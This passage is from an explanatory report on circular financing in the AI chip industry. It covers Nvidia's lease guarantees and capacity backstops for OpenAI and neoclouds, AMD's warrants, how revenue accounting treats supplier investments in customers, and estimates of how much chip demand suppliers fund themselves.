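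The 60 in the example is the number to worry about. Nvidia argues that many companies already use its chips and CUDA, its programming platform, so another cloud company or lab could take over the site. That is plausible if OpenAI fails for reasons of its own, such as losing its customers to a rival lab. But State of AI points out that OpenAI might instead fail because demand for AI has fallen, in which case replacement tenants would be scarce too. Nobody has had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of this size, so there is no comparable price.

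The contract may further reduce the number of potential tenants. It reserves the site for Nvidia's equipment for at least 20 years, which would deter a tenant that wanted to install Google's or AMD's chips. Nvidia could presumably waive this restriction if it faced a large payment.

### OpenAI's promise to repay

OpenAI has agreed to "reimburse and indemnify NVIDIA for any and all amounts actually paid", according to an 8-K passage quoted in State of AI. If Nvidia paid 40 in the example, OpenAI would owe it 40. State of AI argues that Nvidia probably could not collect this debt, because it would arise only after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent.

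The objection is strong if OpenAI is insolvent. Nvidia would then have to claim alongside other creditors, and the contract puts its claim behind the landlord's until Nvidia has paid the shortfall in full. If Nvidia recovered 10 cents on the dollar, it would get back 4 of its 40. Nvidia has warned investors that it may not recover the money promptly or in full.

But OpenAI could also default while it still had money, perhaps because it found the campus too expensive or no longer needed the space. Its promise to repay Nvidia whatever Nvidia had to pay the landlord removes most of the benefit of defaulting by choice. The promise is less useful if OpenAI cannot pay.

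### When the guarantee ends, and what Nvidia gets

Each guarantee lasts at most 20 years. It ends earlier if OpenAI terminates the lease as its terms allow, or if OpenAI or its parent earns a high enough credit rating. OpenAI can also replace Nvidia's support with a letter of credit or similar promise from a strongly rated bank or insurer. If a new tenant replaces OpenAI, Nvidia can also be released if that tenant's credit rating is high enough.

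State of AI describes the guarantee as a substitute for a credit rating, which seems right. Nvidia is therefore likely to stay liable for longest if OpenAI's finances remain weak.

In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. This exclusivity is commercially valuable because a 20-year lease could cover several generations of chips, and Nvidia would be the main supplier each time. It is less clear how much influence it gives Nvidia over OpenAI. The landlord and tenant also cannot amend the lease without Nvidia's written consent.

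In its post, Nvidia denies that the arrangement is circular financing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." Kress made a related argument on the August results call, saying "we're not making loans" and that independent investors assess each deal, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. Even if both statements are true, the Ohio deal still fits the definition of circular financing, because a guarantor takes on much of the risk that a lender would otherwise bear.

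### Why $250 billion became $105 billion

In late July, Nvidia was reportedly in talks about a $250 billion backstop for the campus and another $350 billion to finance its chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). By mid-August, the proposed guarantee had fallen to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). State of AI, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes the cut to investors' concerns about the risk.

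Most of the reduction seems to come from covering less of the campus. The July figure apparently covered the whole site, which would have about 8 gigawatts of IT load, and worked out to roughly $31 billion per gigawatt. The signed guarantee comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt. If Nvidia later supported the rest of the site at that rate, the total would approach $200 billion. Shareholders still have less risk than under the July plan, because Nvidia can decide whether to support the second half after seeing how the first is going.

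The financing of the chips is also unsettled. In August Nvidia signed preliminary memorandums of understanding with several large investment firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Nvidia may guarantee part of the residual value in some projects. Such guarantees would add to the Ohio cap, but Nvidia had not committed to any when it filed its August report.

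### Nscale and the smaller lease guarantees

Nvidia started with much smaller guarantees for neoclouds. One covers the lease of a data-centre campus in Texas where Nscale, a British neocloud, is installing Nvidia chips for Microsoft to use. Microsoft has excellent credit, but the tenant is Nscale. If Nscale failed, the landlord could not simply charge Microsoft the rent, so Nvidia's guarantee was still useful to the landlord.

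In return for this support, Nvidia received warrants, which are rights to buy shares, in Nscale. In AMD's deals, the supplier instead gives the customer warrants on its own shares. Nvidia's warrants reward it for taking the risk because they gain value if Nscale prospers. But they give it little protection, because if Nscale collapses, they lose their value at about the time the landlord asks Nvidia to pay.

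Nvidia first disclosed a guarantee of this type in late 2025, with a cap of $860 million, according to State of AI. The guarantee is probably for the lease on Nscale's Texas project, which was announced in October 2025, although Nvidia does not name the tenant in its accounts. By July 2026, Nvidia had guaranteed up to $3.5 billion for neoclouds. The tenants had put $712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party, enough to cover about a fifth of that maximum. The maximum falls as the tenants pay their landlords over five to seven years. The Ohio deal raised Nvidia's total guarantees to $108.5 billion, about 31 times the July figure.

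Nvidia sometimes goes further and signs the lease itself. At the end of July it had committed $20 billion to data-centre leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies. Until it passes them on, Nvidia is the tenant and will owe the rent once the leases begin.

### CoreWeave and unsold capacity

A neocloud can have a building and chips but still lack customers. CoreWeave's agreement with Nvidia reduces that risk. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's own customers do not use, provided CoreWeave delivers a working service.

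Suppose a neocloud has capacity worth $100 million a year and rents out $70 million of it. Under a full backstop, Nvidia pays for the other $30 million. If the neocloud rents out $95 million the next year, Nvidia pays for $5 million. A lender can then count on close to $100 million a year, which makes a loan to buy more Nvidia chips look much safer.

Nvidia offered similar terms more widely in the quarter that ended in July 2026. It commits to renting capacity, typically for six years, from certain neoclouds that buy its systems. These commitments totaled $36 billion, about ten times its lease guarantees for neoclouds. A neocloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers better terms, which reduces what Nvidia owes. In some cases Nvidia also receives a share of the revenue from those customers.

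These terms leave Nvidia with capacity that nobody else wants, usually when rental prices are low. It can use some of that capacity for its own research, so not all the money would be wasted. But Nvidia warned investors that it may be unable to use or resell everything it has agreed to buy.

A backstop would probably cost Nvidia money earlier in a downturn than a lease guarantee, because Nvidia has to pay for unsold capacity while the neocloud is still solvent but pays under a lease guarantee only after the tenant defaults. Backstop payments could keep the neocloud in business and prevent a default on its lease. If Nvidia has given the same neocloud both kinds of support, simply adding the two maximum amounts would be wrong.

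### Similar support from AMD, Broadcom and Google

Other suppliers have made similar promises, mostly for smaller amounts. In February 2026 *The Information* reported that AMD was backing a $300 million loan from Goldman Sachs to Crusoe, a neocloud that would use the money to buy AMD's chips. AMD would rent the chips itself if Crusoe could not find customers for them. Broadcom, which helps Google and other companies design their own AI chips, has also used its credit to support customers' financing.

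Google has backed leases that Fluidstack, another neocloud, signed with former bitcoin miners that now build data centres. In 2025 Google agreed to cover up to about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to one of these landlords, TeraWulf, and received warrants for roughly 14% of TeraWulf's shares. These warrants are a better hedge than warrants in Fluidstack would be, because if Fluidstack failed, Google's payments would help to keep TeraWulf in business.

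## How do these deals change reported revenue and profit?

When a chipmaker buys shares in a lab and the lab buys its chips, the chipmaker may have made a sale and a separate investment, or it may have sold the chips at a discount. Its reported revenue depends on which description fits, and that depends mostly on whether the shares were worth what it paid.

### When a seller pays its customer

US companies report revenue under ASC 606, a standard written by the private Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The standard calls value that a seller gives its customer, such as cash, credits or shares, "consideration payable to a customer". Deloitte's *Summary of the June Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2026) explains that the seller must subtract this value from its revenue unless it gets a distinct good or service from the customer in return. A chipmaker that sells chips for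 10 and gives the buyer a rebate of 2 has revenue of 8.

If the chipmaker instead pays the buyer a fair price of 2 to rent computing the chipmaker needs, it reports revenue of 10 and a separate expense of 2. If it pays 3 for computing worth 2, it subtracts the extra 1 from its revenue. A seller that cannot reasonably estimate the value of what it received must subtract the whole payment from revenue.

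Nvidia has committed $36 billion to renting capacity from neoclouds that buy its systems, through deals called capacity backstops. If Nvidia uses that capacity for research or resells it, it has bought a service. If it pays for chips that sit idle, the payment looks more like a partial refund to the neocloud, and Nvidia would have a harder time justifying not deducting it from revenue.

Although the standard refers to goods and services, which don't include shares, accountants apply much the same test when a supplier invests in a customer. If the supplier buys shares at fair value, the purchase is an ordinary investment. Anything it pays above fair value is a discount on what it sells. If the supplier negotiated the investment and the sale with the same customer as a package, it has to consider them together, even if they are in separate documents.

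### A worked example

Suppose a supplier pays 10 for a customer's shares, and the customer spends that 10 on chips that cost the supplier 3 to make. Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold.

| | Shares worth 10 | Shares worth 6 | Shares worth 6, recorded at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Cost of the chips | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gross profit | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Shares listed as an asset | 10 | 6 | 10 |
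| Later write-down of the shares | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Profit after the write-down | 7 | 3 | 3 |

If the shares are worth only 6, the supplier has overpaid by 4, so in effect the customer got 10 of chips for 6. The last column shows the same purchase with the shares recorded at 10. When the supplier later writes them down to 6, it reports an investment loss of 4. Its total profit is then 3, as it should have been from the start. But the loss appears below revenue and gross profit, possibly years later, and reported sales stay at 10.

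In all three columns, the supplier pays 10 for the shares, gets 10 back for the chips and spends 3 making them, so it ends up with 3 less cash than it started with.

A later fall in the shares' value does not prove that the supplier overstated its revenue. If the shares were worth 10 on the day of the deal, revenue of 10 was correct, even if the customer lost its users a year later. The auditor has to judge what the shares were worth at the time, which is difficult when the customer is a private lab.

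If a supplier accepted shares worth 6 as payment for chips, with no cash changing hands, it would report revenue of 6. Adding a cash payment of 10 in each direction shouldn't raise that revenue to 10. FASB clarified the accounting for sales paid for in shares in a rule change that, according to the Journal of Accountancy, takes effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026.

#### Why the price is hard to check

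Unlike a financial investor, a supplier can overpay for a lab's shares and still make money, because it also earns a profit on the chips it sells to the lab. In the example, the supplier breaks even with shares worth only 3, provided that the customer would not have bought the chips otherwise. Nvidia's gross margin, its gross profit as a share of revenue, is about 75%, so it could overpay by more than the supplier in the example and still break even.

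The price a supplier agrees to pay for a lab's shares is therefore weak evidence of what the lab is worth. Nvidia bought OpenAI's shares in February 2026 at the price set for the whole funding round, which makes the price somewhat better evidence. But Amazon, another investor in that round, sells OpenAI computing, and SoftBank owns part of the company developing OpenAI's Ohio campus. The price paid by investors with nothing to sell to OpenAI would be a better guide.

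NVIDIA bought $42.4 billion of shares in the six months to 26 July 2026 and had revenue of $177.8 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). If every recipient was a customer and 10% of the money was overpayment, its revenue should have been about $4.2 billion, or 2.4%, lower. If 40% was overpayment, as in the example, its revenue should have been about $17 billion, or 9.5%, lower.

The 40% case is extreme, and some of the money went to companies that are not mainly customers. Even a mistake of that size would not account for most of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia publishes its revenue after any such deduction, so readers cannot tell from that figure whether Nvidia has made one.

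### Warrants given to customers

The accounting is stricter in one respect when AMD gives customers warrants on its own shares. OpenAI and Meta give AMD nothing separate in return, so AMD has no investment to record and must deduct the warrants' value from revenue as a discount. If a supplier sells chips for $10 and gives the buyer warrants worth $4, it reports revenue of $6. Lugo (2019), in *FASB Issues Narrow Rules to Simplify Accounting for Share-Based Payments to Customers*, compares such payments to a cash rebate.

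The supplier values the warrants once, on the date it grants them, and spreads the deduction over the customer's purchases. FASB's *Clarifications to Share-Based Consideration Payable to a Customer* (2025) changed the rules so that a purchase target the customer must meet to earn shares counts as a performance condition, according to the accounting firm Baker Tilly. The supplier must therefore estimate whether the customer will probably reach the target, and makes the deduction only if so.

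AMD granted OpenAI a warrant in October 2025 but recorded the first charge, of $1.1 billion, only when it began shipping the chips. Under the accounting standard, AMD should deduct this charge from revenue.

AMD values the warrants when it grants them, so the amount it deducts from revenue may turn out much smaller than the cost to its shareholders. AMD's shares traded at around $200 when it signed the Meta deal, so the 160 million shares Meta could earn were worth about $32 billion. That is the most AMD can ever deduct for Meta's warrant. At November's price of about $484, the same shares would be worth $77 billion.

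AMD's estimate of the warrants' value has to allow for the chance that its share price will miss the targets in the contract. If Meta buys all the chips but AMD's shares never reach $600, AMD still deducts the warrants' full estimated value from revenue, although it never issues the last batch of shares.

Warrants make the discount easier to see than share purchases do. A company that grants warrants to its customer has to reduce its reported revenue, while a company that buys its customer's shares can report the full sale as long as its auditor accepts the share price.

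### What the customer records

Accounting rules for buyers mirror those for sellers. A buyer generally treats value received from its supplier as a reduction in the price. Meta, for example, buys AMD chips for its own data centres. If it pays 10 for chips and receives warrants worth 4, it should record the chips as an asset of 6.

Meta then depreciates that cost, spreading it as an expense over the years it uses the chips. Assuming a four-year life, the expense would be 1.5 a year instead of 2.5. The warrants therefore raise Meta's reported profit by 1 in each of the four years, in addition to any gain Meta makes if AMD's shares rise.

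A lab that sells its own shares to a supplier gets no such reduction. The money it receives is not income, and it records its chips or computing at the full price, just as it would if a pension fund had bought the shares. But the supplier reports its profit on delivery, while a customer that buys chips spreads the cost over several years. In the example, the supplier reports a gross profit of 7 in the first year and the customer reports a cost of only 2.5. The two companies' combined results therefore look healthy that year, in large part because of this difference in timing.

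### Investment gains in Nvidia's profit

A supplier's stake in its customer can also increase the supplier's profit without any further sales. The supplier revalues listed shares to the market price every quarter. It can usually keep unlisted shares at their original cost until the customer sells similar shares at a different price. If a chipmaker buys shares in a lab and the lab later sells similar shares at twice the price, the chipmaker records a gain equal to its original investment but receives no cash. The chipmaker may help set that price by buying shares in the new round.

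Nvidia held $42.8 billion of listed shares and $51.2 billion of unlisted securities on 26 July 2026. Together they made up about $94 billion, or 29% of its total assets, up from $35 billion and 17% six months earlier. Purchases minus sales account for about $35 billion of the increase, and gains for almost all the rest.

The gains appear below operating income, the profit from a company's ordinary business. Nvidia also publishes an adjusted net income that excludes these gains. The table shows the two quarters in billions of dollars.

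| | Quarter to 26 April 2026 | Quarter to 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 81.6 | 96.2 |
| Operating income | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| Gains on shares | 15.9 | 7.8 |
| Net income | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Adjusted net income | 45.5 | 54.0 |

In the April quarter, the gains made up about 23% of Nvidia's profit before tax. They were half as large in the July quarter, so Nvidia's net income rose by only 2% while its operating income rose by 19%. Gains this large can make the business look better than it was in one quarter and worse in the next. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia reported earnings of $2.70 a share, or $2.68 after its adjustments, so gains made little difference to that quarter's profit.

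Not all of these gains come from circular financing. Nvidia also owns shares in companies such as Intel that are not mainly its customers, and its results do not break down the gains by company. Amazon is a clearer example because it reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on its investment in Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from Amazon.

A larger stake can reduce the investor's reported profit. Microsoft owns enough of OpenAI that it includes a share of OpenAI's losses in its own results, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. OpenAI's spending on Azure increased Microsoft's revenue at the same time. In the next quarter, OpenAI's reorganisation contributed to a $7.6 billion gain for Microsoft, although OpenAI was still losing money.

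#### Sales that customers have not paid for

Nvidia's operations brought in $24.1 billion of cash in the July quarter, less than half of its net income of $59.7 billion. Investment gains, which bring in no cash, account for some of the difference. The largest part of it was a $22.3 billion rise in receivables, the money customers owe for goods they have already received.

At the end of July, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, equal to about 60 days of sales, up from about 45 days three months earlier. Giving customers a few weeks to pay is normal, and deliveries late in the quarter could explain the increase. But if the number of days kept rising, it could mean that Nvidia was financing its customers by waiting longer for its money. That financing would not appear among its investments or guarantees.

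### The October 2026 proposal

On 22 October 2026, FASB proposed changing the rules on consideration payable to a customer when the payment goes to somebody other than the customer. Bramwell (2026) reports in *FASB Aims to Clarify Revenue Accounting for Consideration Payable to a Customer* that the change is meant to reduce differences in how companies account for these payments.

*When Companies Pay Their Customers, What Counts as Revenue?* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace that charges merchants a fee and offers shoppers discounts. The merchants are its customers, but the discounts go to the shoppers. If the marketplace collects $100 million in fees and gives $8 million in discounts, it could report either $100 million of revenue and an $8 million marketing expense, or $92 million of revenue. Its profit would be the same either way.

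FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force, a group that advises it on narrow accounting problems, considered three tests in June:

- **A promise or a price cut.** The seller applies the customer rule if it promised its customer, openly or by implication, that it would make the payment. It also does so if the payment is really a price cut that the customer could reasonably expect.
- **An open promise or the main benefit.** The seller applies the rule if it made an explicit promise, or if its customer gets most of the benefit.
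- **Everything.** The seller applies the rule to any payment it makes on its customer's behalf or to its customer's customers.

The task force unanimously chose the promise or price cut, and FASB included that test in its proposal.

#### Would it reach AI deals?

The proposal would change nothing when a supplier invests in a lab that buys chips directly from it, because the existing rule already applies. It could matter when the lab buys from a cloud company that is the supplier's customer. Anthropic, for example, is a customer of Microsoft, which is a customer of Nvidia.

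Under the proposed test, Nvidia would have to consider whether it promised Microsoft to invest in Anthropic, or whether Microsoft expected the investment as a form of discount. The three companies announced their partnership together, but this alone does not show that Nvidia made this promise. Under the broadest of the three tests, Nvidia would have had to examine the investment in any case.

Lease guarantees seem a more natural fit. If OpenAI defaulted and Nvidia paid the Ohio landlord, Nvidia would be keeping an express promise to pay on a customer's behalf. Bureaucracy Times mentions a similar arrangement in retail, in which shops pay banks to offer shoppers promotional financing. Nvidia could reply that the payment is a loan because OpenAI has to pay it back, but that argument would be weaker if OpenAI were insolvent.

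Even where the proposal applied, it might not reduce reported revenue. Deloitte notes that the task force did not intend to change the test for whether a seller has bought something distinct. A supplier that invested in its customer's customer could still argue that it had paid a fair price for the shares. The proposal clarifies whose payments count but does not resolve the harder problem of how to value a private lab.

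If a supplier pays a customer 15 for shares worth 3 and sells it chips for 10, the overpayment of 12 exceeds the sale by 2. The supplier might report revenue of minus 2, or zero revenue and an expense of 2. Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 19 Meeting* (2026) reports that the board discussed negative revenue from customer payments but decided not to take up that subject for now either.

### Where round-tripping begins

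Discounts and share values affect revenue only if there was a real sale. Under ASC 606, the contract must have commercial substance, meaning the seller expects it to change the size, timing or risk of its future cash flows. The buyer must also gain control of the goods, and the seller must expect to collect the money.

Homestore, which ran property-listing websites, failed this test in 2001. It paid vendors inflated prices for services and technology. The vendors used the money to buy advertising from media companies, which then bought advertising from Homestore. Homestore counted its own cash as revenue when it came back. In September 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged three former executives with inflating revenue by $46 million over three quarters.

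In both Homestore's scheme and the arrangement between Nvidia, Anthropic and Microsoft, money leaves one company, passes through two others and comes back as sales. But Homestore overpaid for things so that the money would return, and its executives hid the links from its auditors. In the newer arrangement, Anthropic uses the computing it pays for, Nvidia owns shares that can lose value, and the companies announced both the investment and the purchases.

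A company can also record a real sale incorrectly. A chipmaker that delivers working chips but overstates the value of its customer's shares has reported too much revenue, as in the third column of the example. Whether this is fraud depends largely on what its managers knew. The SEC can act against a company for inaccurate books without proving that anyone intended to deceive investors.

In November 2026, US newspapers reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges, and the *Wall Street Journal* could not determine its exact focus. The inquiry may not concern Nvidia's investments in customers.

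### What labs count as revenue

Labs' sales figures help readers judge how much of the suppliers' money the labs could eventually replace, but the figures are not fully comparable. Labs usually publish annualized revenue, which projects sales from a recent period, often one month, over a full year. A lab with sales of $4 billion in September has annualized revenue of $48 billion, even if it has earned much less over the past twelve months. ASC 606 does not define this measure.

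*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes how a difference in definitions confused investors in October. The *Financial Times* reported on 8 October that OpenAI had told investors its sales were running at nearly $50 billion a year by late September. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier. Investors had increased OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales of its models through cloud partners and OpenAI does not.

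Suppose a business pays a cloud company 100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps 25. Under ASC 606, the lab reports revenue of 100 and a cost of 25 if it controls the service before the customer receives it, or revenue of 75 if the cloud company controls it. The lab's profit before other costs is 75 either way. A lab could also leave partner sales out of its headline figure, which would be a choice about presentation rather than accounting rules.

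The choice of revenue definition can change how expensive a lab looks. At its August valuation of roughly $852 billion, OpenAI was worth about 17 times its annualized revenue if that was $50 billion, and about 12 times if it was $70 billion. On the day of the report, CoreWeave's shares fell by 8%, Oracle's by 6% and Nvidia's by 3%. Cape Fear Advisors does not claim that the report caused the falls. If it did, investors were reacting at least partly to a definition, since OpenAI's customers had not spent any less.

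Start-ups may also mix revenue with contracts that have yet to produce any. *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) reports that founders and investors have questioned whether companies clearly separate the two. The difference can be large. Nscale, a neocloud, listed $103.4 billion of long-term customer contracts at the end of August 2026, but only $2.6 billion of that was active, and its 2025 revenue was $33 million.

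## How much of the demand for AI chips comes from outside the loop?

In the nine months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares and had revenue of $293.6 billion. If all of that investment had come back as orders, it would have paid for about a fifth of Nvidia's sales. Outside revenue is money that enters the loop from customers whom the suppliers did not fund. The other four fifths of sales would not all be outside revenue, because a supplier's backing can also persuade others to lend to its customers. Nvidia and its critics mostly agree on the amounts but disagree about how many chips the customers would have bought without Nvidia's help.

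### The critics' reasons

Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said in July 2026 that companies increasingly use capital "to fund future AI customers". Billy Leung, an investment strategist at Global X Management, called Nvidia's planned guarantee for OpenAI a reminder of "funding strain" as much as a sign of demand, presumably because a customer with plenty of willing lenders would not need a guarantee (both quoted in Bass and Hsu, *Nvidia's $1 trillion deals revive fear of AI circular financing*).

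James Kisner of Water Tower Research, the analyst who described Nvidia as "double exposed", also told Osmonbekov that a cynic could accuse Nvidia of generating its own demand, and that the stock market rewards it for the spending. On 18 November investors valued Nvidia at $3.7 trillion, about ten times its revenue over the previous four quarters. At the same multiple, an extra $1 billion of yearly revenue would add about $10 billion to that value. Nvidia's shareholders could then gain even if the investment that brought in the sales became worthless, but only while investors believed those sales would last.

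In August, after news that Nvidia and several investment firms planned to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure, the short seller Jim Chanos compared the plan to the financial engineering that preceded the 2008 crisis. He joked that those involved might next meet at a congressional hearing in 2031, according to *回应“5000亿美元融资质疑”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The annual cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's bonds against default rose that day to about $77,000, or 77 basis points. That is still low, so bondholders were less worried than Chanos.

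### Nvidia's reply

Huang's main answer is that Nvidia's investments are small compared with what its customers raise elsewhere. In January 2026 he called the idea of circularity "ridiculous" because Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave was "a small percentage" of the money CoreWeave would have to raise. *Is there an AI bubble?*, a public map of AI deals maintained by the marketing educator Will Francis, reports that Huang said in September that Nvidia puts in a little money and "a lot of money comes back".

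Nvidia has also argued that OpenAI will pay its own lease in Ohio and that independent investors assess each deal. Kress added in November that the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to commit money before Nvidia is liable, though they may do so because they know the guarantee will follow.

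Nvidia also invests to keep customers from moving to rival chips. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that Huang defended the investments by saying it was important that Nvidia's chips power all the top AI models.

A shortage of chips would also help Nvidia's case. If Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers can make, a customer it funds gets chips that someone else would have bought, and Nvidia's total sales stay the same. Kress told analysts in November that the suppliers were "working feverishly to build more". However, the other buyers waiting for chips may be neoclouds that Nvidia has also backed. The argument also weakens as supply grows, and Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

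Huang's remark that a little money brings a lot back fits both positions, because the other investors may have invested anyway or may have invested only because Nvidia did.

Two deals from July 2026 suggest that supplier money sometimes increases purchases. Nvidia said it would invest $1 billion in Naver, a South Korean internet company, to help finance a data centre that will use Nvidia's hardware. Bass and Hsu report that the money will allow Naver to more than triple the size of the site. Nvidia also invested in Safe Superintelligence, a lab started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. According to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, the investment will let the lab increase its compute tenfold. Both companies might have found the money elsewhere, but the announcements attribute the extra capacity to Nvidia's investment.

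### Why a supplier might sensibly fund its customers

A seller with high margins can profit from lending to a customer that a bank would turn down. Suppose a start-up wants to borrow $100 million to buy chips, and a lender would expect to recover only $60 million. A bank would refuse because it would expect to lose $40 million. A chipmaker with Nvidia's 75% gross margin would spend $25 million making the chips and expect to recover $60 million, a gain of $35 million.

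This holds only if the start-up could not have bought the chips otherwise. If someone else would have paid for them, the chipmaker would have earned $75 million without lending, so the loan costs it $40 million. Supplier finance is most profitable when it creates a sale. That is a sound commercial reason to lend, but it also means Nvidia can profit from funding purchases that no independent lender would support.

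Suppliers may also know more than banks about their customers, as the BIS researchers argued. Nvidia said it had obtained "rare access" to Safe Superintelligence's closely guarded research, which few banks could expect. If suppliers do judge customers better than banks, outsiders can learn something useful about a customer from a supplier's willingness to lend to it.

Other lenders may also hold back because of the labs' weak credit. Google agreed to back Anthropic's lease payments at five data-centre sites, which helped Anthropic obtain what amounts to a $35 billion loan, according to Bass and Hsu. The supplier is filling a gap in the market if lenders only lacked information about these companies or experience with them, but it is taking on a risk that lenders rejected if they had examined the loans carefully.

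### Dividing Nvidia's investments by its sales

Nvidia's share purchases have grown much faster than its sales. The table compares the two over matching periods, in billions of dollars, using figures from Nvidia and Osmonbekov.

| Period | Shares bought | Revenue | Shares bought as a percentage of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months to October 2025 | 4.95 | 147.8 | 3% |
| Six months to July 2026 | 42.4 | 177.8 | 24% |
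| Three months to October 2026 | 15.7 | 115.8 | 14% |
| Nine months to October 2026 | 58.1 | 293.6 | 20% |

Nvidia's $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares probably explains much of the peak in the first half of 2026. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter that ends in January 2027. If Nvidia bought no more shares, its share purchases would equal about 14% of its revenue for the year.

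The 20% could overstate how much Nvidia depends on its own money. Some recipients, such as the chipmakers Intel and Marvell, are not mainly Nvidia's customers. Kress also told analysts that Nvidia wants to provide capital to its suppliers. Labs spend part of what they receive on salaries, rent and other companies' chips, and some could have raised the same money from other investors.

The calculation could also understate the dependence. Nvidia's guarantees, which Kress put at $118 billion in November, and its $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds can help customers borrow without adding to its share purchases. The largest guarantee has probably done little for 2026 sales, because Nvidia does not expect the first Ohio lease to begin before 2028. The calculation also leaves out money from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can end up paying for Nvidia's chips.

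Nvidia also gives certain customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large data-centre builds. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose by $24.6 billion in the six months to July. The shares Nvidia bought were equal to 24% of its revenue for that period, and adding the increase in customer debt raises the figure to 38%. But much of that increase is ordinary trade credit that grows with sales, and customers with strong credit could have borrowed elsewhere.

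Different assumptions about the same $58.1 billion produce very different answers:

| Assumption | Sales linked to the investment | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Half the money returns as orders | $29 billion | 10% of all revenue |
| All of it returns | $58 billion | 20% of all revenue |
| All of it returns, through customers other than hyperscalers | $58 billion | 48% of data-centre sales to those customers |
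| Every $10 billion brings $35 billion of orders | $203 billion | 69% of all revenue |

The last row applies NewStreet Research's estimate for the abandoned OpenAI plan to all of Nvidia's investments. The result is almost certainly too high, because many recipients are not labs and the estimate attributes to Nvidia every dollar that other investors and lenders contribute. It seems reasonable to estimate that Nvidia's own cash paid for 10% to 20% of sales. Public figures are not enough for a comparable estimate of the sales that would disappear without Nvidia's support.

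Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), likewise wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The review attributes the difficulty to companies that own parts of one another and have promised to buy from and finance one another.

### UBS's 13 percent

In October 2025, the Swiss bank UBS published a reassuring estimate in *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* that the OpenAI deal would represent up to 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue. UBS assumed that OpenAI would deploy one gigawatt in the second half of 2026, at a total cost of $50 billion to $60 billion. Nvidia would receive $35 billion of that and might reinvest $10 billion in OpenAI. The 13% is the $35 billion divided by the $272 billion in revenue that analysts expected for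 Nvidia.

The 13% therefore measures Nvidia's sales to one customer under one agreement, including purchases that others would have funded. Nvidia's own $10 billion would have been less than 4% of its projected revenue.

Most of these assumptions no longer hold. The plan lapsed, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI instead of $10 billion, and Nvidia's revenue passed $272 billion within nine months. The same $35 billion of sales would be about 8% of the revenue Nvidia currently forecasts for the year. But UBS did not try to count Nvidia's other investments, so its figure does not measure the share of all Nvidia's sales that supplier money supports.

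### Why the headline totals mislead

In late July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was working on deals that could be worth more than $750 billion. It also reported more than $540 billion of similar deals that Nvidia had announced that week or earlier in the year. The $750 billion included a $500 billion agreement with SK Group, the parent of the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, and the $540 billion total seems to include the same agreement.

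The SK agreement is mostly trade. Huang said the amount included Nvidia's purchases of memory chips as well as SK's purchases of Nvidia's supercomputers. Nvidia's payments to a supplier for parts are a cost of making its products, so they shouldn't count as customer financing.

| Headline amount | What it included | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion for OpenAI, September 2025 | Planned share purchases in a letter of intent | Lapsed; Nvidia bought $30 billion of shares instead |
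| $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus, July 2026 | A guarantee under discussion | Signed in August with a cap of $105 billion |
| $350 billion for OpenAI's chips, July 2026 | Financing under discussion | No agreement by Nvidia's August report |
| More than $500 billion with SK Group, July 2026 | Purchases in both directions | Announced |
| More than $500 billion with investment firms, August 2026 | Money that outside investors may provide over time | Preliminary memorandums |

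These headline amounts add up to $1.7 trillion. Of that, Nvidia is known to have paid or guaranteed only the $30 billion and the $105 billion, and it may never have to pay the guarantee. Francis marks each deal on his map as completed, signed, a letter of intent or paused, which is more useful than a single total.

Adding up signed contracts or announced gigawatts can also mislead. If Anthropic commits to buying computing from Microsoft and Microsoft orders chips to provide it, both contracts depend partly on the same money from Anthropic's customers. Comparing Nvidia's holdings with a quarter's revenue is also unhelpful, because the value of the holdings includes price gains and shares bought in earlier years. Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026) reports that they were worth $109.7 billion in October.

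### The hyperscalers' own cash

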